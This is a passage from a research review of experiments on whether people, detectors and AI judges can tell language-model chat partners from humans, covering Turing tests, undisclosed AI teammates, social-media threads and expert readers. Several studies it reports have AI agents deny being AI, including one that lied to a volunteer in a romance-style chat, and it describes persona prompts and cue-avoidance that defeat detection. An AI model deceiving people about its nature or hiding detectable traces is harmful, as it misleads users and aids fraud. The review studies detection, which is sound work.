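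Most of the conversation judges in this study read finished exchanges between two people, two machines, or one of each, rather than taking part themselves. They called 66 per cent of the human speakers human and 47 per cent of the machine speakers machines, which gives a d′ of about 0.34. BlenderBot, when talking to another machine, passed as human 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than people talking to each other did.

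Zhang and colleagues also ran a small live test closer to Turing's game. Using a phone app, a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo for 1 to 20 exchanges, then said which was which. The judges were right every time, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. Judges could recognize GPT-3.5-Turbo when it refused a question because it was an AI program, and its replies differed from human ones in length and timing. The researchers then replaced it with LLaMA-3-70B and disabled that model's safeguards. Over 188 games with the new model, 28 judges were not always right.

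### Credit for the prompt

One objection to Jones and Bergen's conclusion is that the persona prompt, rather than the model, fooled the judges. The prompt did lower the judges' d′ substantially, from 0.51 to −0.87 against GPT-4.5 and from 0.43 to −0.21 against LLaMa. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges.

Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that people wrote ELIZA's rules too. A language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the persona's behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. However, Jones and Bergen concede that strong models apparently could not work out for themselves what would seem human, even when told they were in a Turing test.

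In the Finnish study, the model wrote the persona. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked it to suggest a prompt. The prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, hesitates, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. It also warned against lists, textbook structure and constant friendly validation. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which they acknowledge may have helped. A model can therefore write an effective persona when asked. But the study didn't test a simpler prompt for comparison, so it doesn't show how much ChatGPT 5.2 depended on the persona.

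Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial stylistic tricks cannot explain the wins, because a winning model has to seem more human than the person it is compared with. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that uses slang can beat a person who writes standard English if judges treat slang as a sign of humanity. Something similar happened in Finland, where judges who relied on colloquial language were usually wrong.

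For online trust, it matters little whether the model or the prompt makes a machine seem human, because an operator who wants to deceive people can write a persona prompt in a few minutes or have a model write it. The prompt matters more for predicting how often people will notice an assistant that nobody has disguised. Judges picked the human over GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt in 64 per cent of games, so they were still wrong in more than a third.

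### More time

Jones and Bergen describe the fifteen-minute games as a replication, and judges again failed to beat chance against the models with a persona. The extra time may still have helped a little compared with the five-minute games. GPT-5's 59 per cent win rate cannot be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 73 per cent because the model changed, but LLaMa and ELIZA were tested in both versions. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent in the longer games and ELIZA's from 27 to 17 per cent. Either fall could be due to chance, and the two versions had different participants. If LLaMa's fall is real, the extra time made judges less likely to mistake it for the human, but they still did not identify it as the machine more often than chance.

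Other evidence on length is mixed. In the five-minute games, judges did better in longer conversations with LLaMa and worse in longer ones with ELIZA, but they could stop early, so those who spotted ELIZA at once may have had shorter games. When every game lasted fifteen minutes, the number of messages had no effect on accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' live test with LLaMA-3-70B, detection improved with more exchanges, up to the limit of eight. When their judges read finished conversations, longer ones improved detection only slightly.

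The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked a median of only five questions. Most of the time went on writing, waiting and answering other people's questions, so the games were easier for the machine than their length suggests. None of these tests resembles an acquaintance that develops over weeks. Jones and Bergen propose games of an hour or several hours, which would better test how well a model could sustain a long-running fraud.

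### Better judges

Jones and Bergen's judges were students and online workers with no training and no reward for being right. The ELIZA games show that they paid some attention, but ELIZA is much easier to catch than GPT-5, since even a judge who skims might notice that one witness keeps turning questions back on the judge. In the older three-party tests, judges caught language models more than 90 per cent of the time, which is another reason to suspect that the people and conditions matter.

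The most direct evidence on expertise comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts. The experts recognised more of the machines' answers than other people did but were no better at recognising human ones. This suggests they were better at telling the two apart, since suspicion alone would also have made them mistake more human answers for machine ones. But they were judging finished answers, mostly from older models, and could not ask their own questions. In Jones and Bergen's games, people who said they knew more about language models did no better, although a survey answer is a weak measure of expertise.

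Practice has shown little benefit so far. Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each trial whether they had been right, then tested them without feedback. The training was short, and accuracy rose slightly but not significantly. In Jones and Bergen's study, accuracy was related to the number of games a judge had completed among Prolific workers, but not among undergraduates.

Judges' effort may also affect their accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' conversation task, people who came into the laboratory judged slightly better than people who took part online. This could reflect closer attention, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways. In Finland, the organisers raffled four €50 gift cards among the participants, regardless of how accurately they judged. Jones and Bergen suggest future experiments with expert judges, payment for correct answers, and practice with feedback.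 Their results therefore apply to ordinary people with little at stake, and a skilled, well-paid judge might do better.

### Livelier humans

A machine wins a three-party game by seeming more human than one particular person, so it could win because that person was dull. The human witnesses in San Diego had to convince the judge that they were human, but they had no character to play and perhaps little reason to try hard. Jones and Bergen accept that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

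Dull human witnesses cannot explain why some machines did better than others, though, because the same pool of people competed against all six and the software chose their opponents at random. People beat ELIZA in 77 per cent of games and GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt in 64 per cent, but beat GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt in only 27 per cent. Livelier humans would probably have lowered every machine's win rate. That could turn GPT-5's narrow lead over people into a draw or a loss, but it would take a larger drop to erase the lead of GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, which won 73 per cent of its games.

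The human witnesses in Finland had an extra handicap because they were judging another game while they answered. But people chatting online are also often distracted, and they rarely try to prove that they are human. An ordinary, half-attentive person may therefore be a fairer comparison than a contestant trying to win, if the aim is to estimate how often a machine would pass in everyday conversation.

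### Too few games to show no difference

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do not identify the human significantly more often than chance, so passing is easier in a small experiment. Their Prolific workers picked the human in 44 of 76 games against GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt. Jones and Bergen describe the model as indistinguishable from humans in that group, but the 95 per cent interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 47 to 69 per cent. For undergraduates against LLaMa with the persona prompt, the interval runs from 45 to 64 per cent. Both results are compatible with guessing and with a moderate ability to spot the machine.

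The fifteen-minute games against LLaMa are much better evidence that judges could not tell the machine from the person. The interval for the judges' accuracy is 36 to 52 per cent, so as a group they were right at most slightly more than half the time. The objection that there were too few games largely disappears for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 with the persona prompt. Their intervals, 22 to 33 per cent and 33 to 49 per cent, are entirely below chance, and a shortage of games cannot explain why judges chose the machine as the human more often than they chose the person.

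## Conversations in which nobody has been warned

The judges in Jones and Bergen's games knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and their only task was to identify it. People online usually talk for some other reason, such as getting advice or finishing a piece of work, and may never consider that the other party could be software.

The best-known explanation for this lack of suspicion is truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014. According to the summary in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people presume others are honest because lying is uncommon and a few prolific liars do most of it. They become suspicious only when they meet a strong trigger, such as a hidden motive, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. People are also better at recognising true statements than lies, as one would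 expect if they judge most statements to be true.

Yan and colleagues extend the theory from whether a partner is honest to whether a partner is human, so that people assume by default that a fluent and responsive partner is a person. The extension is an analogy, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. Until a few years ago, almost nothing except a person could keep up a conversation, so the assumption was nearly always right. It becomes less safe as machines become more common, and ordinary users can't easily tell how common they are.

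To detect a machine in everyday conversation, a person has to become suspicious, stay suspicious long enough to look for evidence, and then weigh that evidence correctly. A judge in a Turing test is suspicious from the start and can use every message to ask a question that might expose a machine, while someone planning a project with strangers writes about the project. If a researcher later asks that person whether one of the strangers was an AI, they have to answer from memory of a conversation in which they weren't testing anyone.

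### Undisclosed teammates

Yan and colleagues recruited adults through Prolific and told them that they would work online with other participants, without mentioning AI. Each person first worked on a task alone, then discussed it by text for ten minutes in a group of three whose members went by names such as Kevin, Stuart and Bob. Some groups ranked salvaged items by their usefulness after a plane crash in a frozen forest. Others debated whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or invented the plot of a film. Zero, one or two of the members in each group were AI agents, and the rest were human. After exclusions, 786 people in 471 groups remained.

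The agents were given prompts but no special training. Their instructions were to write casual messages of 1 to 20 words, with some spelling mistakes and no em dashes, and to jokingly deny being an AI if anybody asked. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted with a probability of one half, which made its timing irregular. Some agents were supportive and praised their teammates' ideas, while others were contrarian and challenged them.

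After the discussion, participants rated how human and how trustworthy each teammate had seemed, then chose "human", "AI" or "not sure" for each. The researchers revealed the deception only at the end of the study.

| Teammate | Called "AI" | Called "human" | "Not sure" | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 217 (32%) | 358 (52%) | 110 (16%) | 685 |
| Human | 245 (28%) | 495 (56%) | 147 (17%) | 887 |

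These counts give the d′ of 0.117 mentioned earlier. Its confidence interval just includes zero, so the participants could tell agents from people only slightly better than chance, if at all.

Even that small d′ may partly reflect differences between groups, since it pools people who worked only with humans and people who worked only with agents. The fairest comparison comes from groups with one agent, where each participant judged one agent and one human after the same conversation. In those groups, d′ was 0.017 for contrarian agents and −0.068 for supportive ones, with upper interval limits of 0.31 and 0.21.

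Participants did no better than chance on any of the tasks. Their d′ was −0.022 for the self-driving car, 0.154 for the plane crash and 0.220 for the film, and all three intervals include zero. The film had to give a central role to a human-level AI, which may have made participants think of AI, but the film's higher d′ could easily be due to chance.

Yan and colleagues also found no link between people's skill at detection and their gender, age, education, employment, region or personality. Scores on a test of AI literacy made no clear difference either. These results are weaker than they sound, because each person made so few judgements and only participants in groups with one agent judged both an agent and a human. Everyone else judged two agents or two humans, so their answers show how readily they say "AI" but not whether they can tell the difference.

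### What an accusation was worth

The participants leaned substantially towards answering "human", with a response bias (c) of about 0.54, or 0.37 without the "not sure" answers. These values are this report's own calculations from Yan and colleagues' counts. Presuming that others are human would produce this bias.

However, participants dropped the presumption quite easily once they were asked. They called 29 per cent of their teammates AI, and more than half of those were people. It seems unlikely that so many participants believed during the discussion that they were talking to a machine. Some probably became suspicious only when they read the question, and then looked back for something odd.

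These accusations carried very little information. An accusation should multiply the odds that a teammate is an AI by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here was only 1.15, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.98 to 1.34. In the experiment, 44 per cent of the judged teammates were agents, compared with 47 per cent of those called "AI" and 42 per cent of those called "human". In a forum where 5 per cent of users were agents, an accusation this weak would raise the probability that the accused user was an agent to 5.7 per cent.

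Participants distinguished agents from people a little more clearly in their ratings than in their verdicts. On a seven-point scale, they rated agents 5.10 on average for humanness and humans 5.40, and for trust the averages were 5.22 and 5.47. Both differences are statistically significant but small, at about 0.18 and 0.17 standard deviations. Since d′ is also a distance in standard deviations, the ratings and verdicts are consistent. A seven-point scale can register an impression too faint to change anyone's choice between "human" and "AI".

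The lower trust in agents had more to do with their manner than with their being machines. Nobody in these conversations knew that the agents were machines. Contrarian agents averaged 4.87 for trust, while supportive agents averaged 5.57, slightly above the figure for humans.

Undetected agents also affected how the groups worked. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) found that contrarian agents made participants feel less safe speaking up and worsened the discussion, while supportive agents improved it. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for how well each participant had detected the agents. The paper apparently drew on the same recruits as the detection study, so it does not independently confirm the detection result.

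### A statistical model that found the agents

The participants did badly even though the conversations contained plenty of evidence. Yan and colleagues measured ten features of each teammate's messages, including response times, variety of vocabulary and emotional tone. They then fitted a statistical model that used these features to estimate the probability that the teammate was an AI, and tested it on groups not used to fit it.

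In 149 groups with one agent and two people, the model separated agents from humans almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.983, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3. It picked out the agent in 95 per cent of cases, compared with a third for guessing. It did about as well using only the words, without response times.

The messages contained good evidence of which teammates were agents, but participants used it poorly. The agents used fewer function words, the small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They also had a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone, and more conversational expressions such as "yeah" and "lol". The prompts had told them to use casual language, so the attempt to disguise them probably created some of this evidence. Participants were less likely to accuse a teammate who wrote conversationally, even though the agents did this more than people. They also tended to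 suspect teammates who replied quickly, although response time did not distinguish agents from people in the groups with one agent.

Comparing people's performance directly with the model's is unfair because the model learned from labelled examples of agents that all followed nearly the same instructions. Participants had no labelled examples and took part in a single short chat while trying to solve a problem. Yan and colleagues accept that other agents may leave different traces, so a model fitted to these agents might fail on others. The model's success shows that the chats contained evidence that could identify agents, but it does not show that a participant could have learned to use that evidence in ten minutes.

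### Readers and posters who had a warning

Several other experiments on online discussion are often mentioned alongside this one, but their participants knew that AI was or might be present. They show how well people can tell AI from humans after being warned, in settings closer to social media than a Turing test is.

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, compared real Reddit discussions with artificial ones. They took posts from December 2023 and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite every comment, keeping the order of replies and each comment's approximate length. Participants saw the real and artificial threads side by side, under the same usernames, and picked the human one, knowing that the other was artificial. Across 1,205 judgements by 203 people, they were right 61 per cent of the time (a d′ of about 0.4), with 66 per cent correct against GPT-4o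 and 56 per cent against Llama.

Readers in the study by Bouleimen and colleagues had an error rate of 39 per cent, whereas guessing would have produced 50 per cent, so they had some ability to tell models from humans. The study counts this as a pass for the models because it exceeds Turing's 30 per cent. The prompt could easily be improved, since it asked the models to act like Reddit users without giving them a persona. The readers could not ask questions, and longer threads did not help them consistently. Accuracy seemed to rise up to eight comments and then fall close to chance at sixteen, perhaps because people stopped reading carefully, but only the result for eight comments differed significantly from the result for one.

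At the University of Notre Dame, Kristina Radivojevic, Nicholas Clark and Paul Brenner had people and bots discuss politics on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. Their paper, *LLMs Among Us* (2024), reports that participants correctly identified other users as human or bot only 42 per cent of the time. The experiment had three four-day rounds, each with a different language model behind the bots. A bot's persona affected participants' verdicts far more than its model did. According to the university's own account, *AI Among Us*, participants knew they were dealing with both humans and bots, but not how many of each there were.

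Fifty per cent, the score expected from guessing, is the wrong benchmark for the 42 per cent figure, because somebody who presumes that most users are human will be wrong more than half the time if bots are in the majority. Bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 responses on this server. The human participants were also harder to recognise than usual, because the researchers had them play personas written in the same way as the bots' prompts.

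*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey in enough detail to estimate how well readers could spot bots. The 1,095 participants each saw two of the Mastodon threads, with five replies per thread, and were asked to mark the replies that came from bots. They also knew that bots were present, and they were again right 42 per cent of the time. In 49 per cent of all judgements they took a bot for a human, and in the other 9 per cent they took a human for a bot. If 70 per cent of the replies came from bots, readers marked 30 per cent of the bots' replies and 30 per cent of the humans'. With any other mix, the hit rate would be lower than the false-alarm rate, so d′ was at most zero, apart from rounding.

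The survey contains little sign of a skilled minority either. Only 54 people classified all five replies correctly in at least one thread, and two of them did so in both of their threads. If everyone had tossed a coin for each reply, about 67 people would have got at least one thread right, and one person would have got both.

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) describes the most recent experiment, in which 221 American students discussed Thanksgiving in nine online threads over four days in November 2026. Three threads had only human members, three included AI agents with no persona, and three included agents with personas that the researchers had built from the writing of real Reddit users. The agents posted under the same kind of display name as the students. All the students, including those in the all-human threads, learned from the consent form that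 AI agents might take part.

In the final questionnaire, 61 per cent of the students in all-human threads thought somebody in their discussion was an AI, compared with 66 per cent in threads with ordinary agents and 64 per cent in threads with persona agents. Treating each student as a judge of the whole thread gives a d′ of about 0.1, close to that of Yan and colleagues' participants. But with only 208 questionnaires, the true difference between threads with and without agents could be as large as 18 percentage points.

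The students were biased the other way, towards reporting a machine, with a c of about −0.3. The warning is one likely reason, but the question also made suspicion easier. Yan and colleagues asked about one teammate at a time, while Chakraborty and colleagues asked whether anybody in the thread was an AI. A student with a 4 per cent chance of suspecting each of 24 other people would suspect at least one of them about 60 per cent of the time. We therefore can't tell from the two values of c how much of the difference came from the warning.

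| Study | Warning beforehand | What participants did | Final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | None | Took part | Was each teammate human or AI? |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | One of the two threads is artificial | Read | Which thread is human? |
| *LLMs Among Us* | Humans and bots are both present | Took part | Is each user human or a bot? |
| Radivojevic and colleagues | Humans and bots are both present | Read | Which replies came from bots? |
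| Chakraborty and colleagues | AI agents may take part | Took part | Was anybody an AI? |

### Noticing without being asked

Every final question in the table prompts suspicion, so none of these experiments shows how many people had noticed anything before they were asked.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of how fraudsters build trust, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) found that people's ability to notice a machine unprompted can differ greatly from their ability to identify one when asked. They told 22 volunteers that the research was about forming relationships online. For a week, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed that both were people. One was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept summaries of earlier days, split its messages into bursts, added typing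 errors and waited before replying.

Some volunteers had doubts, usually because the agent seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it said that it was typing between work projects. The agent sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, but volunteers accepted its apology for being forgetful. Under truth-default theory, such inconsistencies should trigger suspicion, and sometimes they did. But people also make mistakes and excuses, so an innocent explanation was always available.

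The researchers then told the volunteers that one of their partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Guessing would produce a result that good about six times in 100,000. Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, with volunteers reinterpreting oddities they had earlier explained away. Hindsight bias may explain why the answer felt obvious afterwards, but it cannot explain why they chose correctly, since people who were only reinterpreting harmless details would have picked the human just as often. The volunteers must have remembered real differences between the partners and used them only once they knew that one was an AI.

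Those differences were not necessarily signs of a machine. The agent was much more attentive than the human partner, and volunteers sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, so some may have identified it as the AI because it had been unusually kind and available. The volunteers also had an easier task than Yan and colleagues' participants, because they had a week of conversation to draw on and knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI. Readers of the Mastodon threads were also warned but did no better than guessing, so a warning seems to help only if people have useful evidence and some idea of how to interpret it.

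Researchers could measure unprompted suspicion by first asking participants an open question about what the others were like, then counting those who mention bots. Some researchers have avoided a warning by placing agents in a real forum without its users' consent, but this raises an obvious ethical problem. Existing data may also provide part of the answer. Anyone with access to the 16,379 messages that Yan and colleagues logged could search them for participants who asked a teammate whether it was a bot. The same search in the all-human groups would show how often people suspect other humans of being bots.

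## Evidence that is in the text but goes unused

Yan and colleagues' participants could hardly tell their AI teammates from people, but a statistical model identified nearly every agent from the same kind of messages. Zhao and colleagues describe this gap in terms of encoding, the evidence a text contains about its origin, and readout, a judge's use of that evidence. Judges may do no better than chance because the text contains no evidence (a failure of encoding) or because they overlook or misinterpret it (a failure of readout).

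Only a failure of encoding makes detection impossible. If people and machines would write a given message equally often, reading it leaves the odds exactly where they were, and skill cannot help. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best possible judge achieves:

best accuracy = ½ + ½D

D is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a machine writes the text and the probability that a person does. It is 0 if people and machines write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

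Nobody can calculate D for real conversation, because there are far too many possible texts. But any detector that works sets a minimum for D, which is 0.8 if the detector is right 90 per cent of the time. Judges' failure in a Turing test can never prove that a machine writes just like a person, because D could still be large and a better detector might succeed.

Weak evidence also adds up over a conversation. If each message has a d′ of 0.2 and the messages are independent, 25 of them give a combined d′ of √25 × 0.2, or 1. One witness's messages repeat the same habits, so the real gain is smaller, but an ideal judge never does worse with more to read. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, as one would expect if they were misreading the evidence.

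### Two answers to a short story

Zhao and colleagues measured encoding and readout separately, using written answers to the Strange Stories, a psychological test made up of short scenes of irony, deception or misunderstanding. Each scene ends with an open question about what a character is thinking or doing. The researchers collected answers to eight stories from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and kept only the correct ones so that mistakes could not reveal who wrote an answer.

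The 3,824 human judges each made a single judgement. They read a story and two answers, one from a person and one from a model. Half were asked to identify the model's answer and the other half the person's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each assessing answers from its own generation.

| Machine answers from | Judge | d′ when looking for the machine | d′ when looking for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
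| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

These values are on the researchers' own scale, which gives figures about 1.4 times the two-party equivalent. For people, they correspond to roughly 75 and 71 per cent correct against GPT-4, but only 65 and 55 per cent against GPT-5.

The evidence in the text had shrunk much less. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the differences between the two answers on 12 features, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. It identified the source correctly in 98.3 per cent of pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent of pairs with GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were more like people's, but still different enough for a good judge to be right most of the time.

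Like Yan and colleagues' model, this one learned from labelled examples, which people did not have. GPT-5 had none either, yet it scored close to the maximum. It may have had the advantage of judging its own style.

The 92.5 per cent figure applies to written answers, not to live chat. Judges could not ask follow-up questions, and nobody had told the models to imitate a person. An operator who wanted to disguise GPT-5 could easily ask it for typing errors and less punctuation, which would remove some of the evidence that the statistical model used.

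People also scored better when asked to find the machine's answer than when asked to find the human's, even though the two tasks are logically the same when only two answers are on the screen. Jones and Bergen asked their judges to pick the human, which may have been the harder version, although the effect could differ in chat.

### Length, punctuation and typing errors

GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and contained fewer typing errors. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's and differed mainly in their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors.

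People tended to assume that longer answers came from the machine. This worked well against GPT-4, but Zhao and colleagues found that judges still gave length substantial weight against GPT-5, when it was no longer informative. The judges also made little use of punctuation and typing errors. The researchers calculated an index of how well the weight judges gave each feature matched its value as evidence, which is negative when judges read the evidence backwards. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index fell from 0.78 to 0.62 for people looking for the machine and from 0.70 to 0.35 for people looking for the human. When GPT-5 was the judge, the index was 0.92 in both tasks.

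One explanation is that people had learned a rule from older chatbots and not updated it. The results for frequent chatbot users give this some support. When looking for GPT-5's answer, they did not rely on length as others did, weighed punctuation and typing errors appropriately, and scored higher. But they had no advantage in sensitivity when looking for the human's answer, so familiarity with chatbots is at best a partial remedy.

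Similar cues affect judgements of other short texts. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and other choices and said whether a person or a language model had written each one. They were right more often than chance but less than 75 per cent of the time. Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns all influenced their answers, and all three are easy to change with a prompt.

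### A disguise that fools people but not software

Persona prompts might have removed all the evidence from Jones and Bergen's chats. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. Each pair had one conversation with a human witness and one with a machine, and the judge had to pick the human one.

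GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was right 89 per cent of the time when given only the witnesses' messages (d′ of about 1.8). The people who had held the conversations were right 55 per cent of the time (d′ of 0.16). Giving the machine a persona prompt lowered people's accuracy from 69 to 40 per cent but left GPTZero's about the same, so the messages still contained evidence that people did not use.

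That evidence went beyond favourite words. Hager and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies in the witnesses' messages, and it was right only 47 per cent of the time. A small language model trained on the same pairs reached 78 per cent, but it also saw the judge's side of each conversation, so it may have learned partly from how people reacted. The researchers withheld their detailed analysis of the judges' errors because developers could use it to tune their systems to the benchmark.

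The transcripts probably contain more useful evidence than ordinary chats, since the judges were trying to expose a machine. There were also few machines, they are now rather old, and all those with a persona played the same young introvert. GPTZero's result shows that a persona can leave strong traces, but a different persona or a newer model might leave weaker ones.

### Questions that went with correct verdicts

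A judge in a live game can also create evidence by asking something that people and machines answer differently. Jones and Bergen classified the approaches judges took in the five-minute games, often several in one game. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. In 19 per cent, they asked outright whether the witness was human. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

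Judges were most accurate in games where they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. These were not the popular approaches. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, because models learn from huge amounts of writing about these subjects and can easily produce a convincing answer.

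Judges' reasons for their verdicts show a similar mismatch. They most often mentioned style (27 per cent) and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), but were most accurate when they mentioned how directly a witness handled questions or what a witness did not know. One judge chose a witness for not knowing "something that any AI should know". A model can fake ignorance, though, and the persona prompt in the Finnish test told ChatGPT to forget details.

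These are correlations, and Jones and Bergen warn that people who were already good judges may have been more likely to use jailbreaks and strange messages. The witness could also affect both the question and the verdict. Judges met ELIZA and GPT-4o as well as the models with personas, and a judge who already suspected a crude machine might have typed nonsense to confirm it. Nonsense would then correlate with accuracy even if it hadn't helped the judge decide.

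Students asked more logic and mathematics questions, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But students did better than Prolific workers almost whatever they asked, so their choice of questions cannot explain their whole advantage. To find out whether a question works, researchers would have to assign questions to judges at random. They would also have to repeat the test regularly, because a developer who learns that a jailbreak exposes the model can train it to respond as a puzzled person would.

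### People who work with AI prose

Some people use the evidence in longer texts extremely well to tell whether a human or an AI wrote them. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to make this judgment for 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the rest from the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers judged one article at a time, explained each verdict in a paragraph, and never learned whether they were right.

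In the first batch of 60 articles, four people who did not use language models, or did not use them for writing, labelled 57 per cent of the AI-written articles and about 52 per cent of the human-written ones as AI, a d′ of only about 0.1. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. Five people who regularly used language models for writing and editing correctly identified 93 per cent of the AI-written articles and mislabelled only 3 or 4 per cent of the human-written ones, a d′ of more than 3. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

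The researchers noticed that their best early judge edited AI text every day, so they recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well too. Five judges is a small sample, but it is encouraging that experience predicted success. Effort does not easily explain the difference between the groups, since both had to read closely enough to justify their answers.

The less experienced judges suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and expected people to write more correctly than machines. The experts knew that machines' grammar was more correct than people's, and they recognised words that models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed lists of exactly three items, vaguely optimistic endings and quotations that all sounded alike. One expert paid attention to names, and almost two-thirds of GPT-4o's articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah.

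Russell and colleagues then compiled the experts' cues into a guide and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that avoided those cues. The experts' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles, but one expert missed every AI article. That expert had earlier caught 93 per cent of GPT-4o's paraphrased articles but only 17 per cent of those o1-pro wrote without the guide, because the expert took o1-pro's contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. The judges who preferred GPT-4.5's slangy persona to a real person may have made a similar mistake.

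Expertise also seems to help much less with some kinds of text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 native speakers with experience of language research and language models judged almost 9,000 examples in nine languages. Their average accuracy was 87.6 per cent, and close to 100 per cent for answers on a Chinese question site and several sets of news articles, but it was 50.1 per cent for Arabic tweets and 50.7 per cent for Vietnamese Wikipedia text.

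Only one person judged each of those two sets, so the poor results may be partly due to the individual reader. The tweets were also harder because the reader saw them one at a time, whereas most of the other tasks showed a human text next to a machine's. But tweets are the closest of these texts to chat messages. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the tweets' shortness and variety of dialects, which leave less room for two signs of machine writing in longer texts, a lack of concrete detail and a uniform structure. An editor who can spot an AI article may therefore be no better than other people at judging a stranger's two-line reply.

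### Practice in live chat

There is little evidence that people can learn to detect machines in chat. Zhang and colleagues ran the main test of feedback and found no significant gain from a short training session. *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more promising result from a summer camp where middle-school pupils looked for AI impostors in a game called DoppelBot.

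Each pupil in a small team had an AI double, which ran on GPT-4o-mini and copied the pupil's interests and way of writing. Pupils and doubles chatted under code names for 100 seconds at a time, then the pupils voted on whom to remove. On the second day the doubles had more personal information, including the pupils' favourite slang, and their messages became more like the pupils' own. Even so, the share of votes that correctly named an AI rose from 79.3 to 86.7 per cent.

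These percentages overstate how well pupils could tell AIs from humans. In a game with three pupils and three doubles, a pupil who votes at random for one of the other five players will name an AI 60 per cent of the time. Pupils could also recognise their own double at once, because it claimed to be them, and vote for it without judging anybody else. A simple comparison of the two days gives a p-value of 0.10, not significant by the usual standard. A more detailed analysis of the 215 votes found a significant improvement, but there was no control group, and some of the improvement may have come from learning how to play.

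The change in what pupils wrote is more informative. On the first day, 38 per cent of their messages were irrelevant or chaotic, and in only 3 per cent did they try to use something the AI could not know. By the second day, the irrelevant or chaotic share had fallen to 9 per cent and the other had risen to 15 per cent. One pupil asked what colour the wall was. Another asked how many people were in the chat, and the AI counted all six players, though only three were people. The pupils also coordinated their votes more, so some may have followed a classmate instead of detecting the AI themselves.

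Asking about the wall works because everyone in the room can check the answer. Two strangers online aren't in the same room, so a machine could make up an answer. The pupils also knew that half the players were impostors, so the study gives little evidence of whether practice would make anyone more likely to suspect a machine in an ordinary chat. Some researchers have trained people to recognise bot accounts, but a profile offers different evidence from a conversation.

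### When one AI judges another

Results for AI judges seem to conflict. GPT-5 did far better than people on written answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that even simple classifiers trained for the task beat human judges by a wide margin. But *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

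The answer format may explain much of the conflict. If each test had required the judge to choose between one human and one machine, guessing would have found about 49 of the machines. The chatbots found only three, which suggests that they were free to call everyone human and nearly always did. They may therefore have been extremely biased towards answering "human" and still been able to detect some difference.

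*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives an example of such a leaning. In a pilot study, four commercial models judged short German chat messages written by students, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across several versions of the question, no model labelled more than 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were also among the judges, and they labelled at most 7 and 14 per cent of their own messages as AI, respectively.

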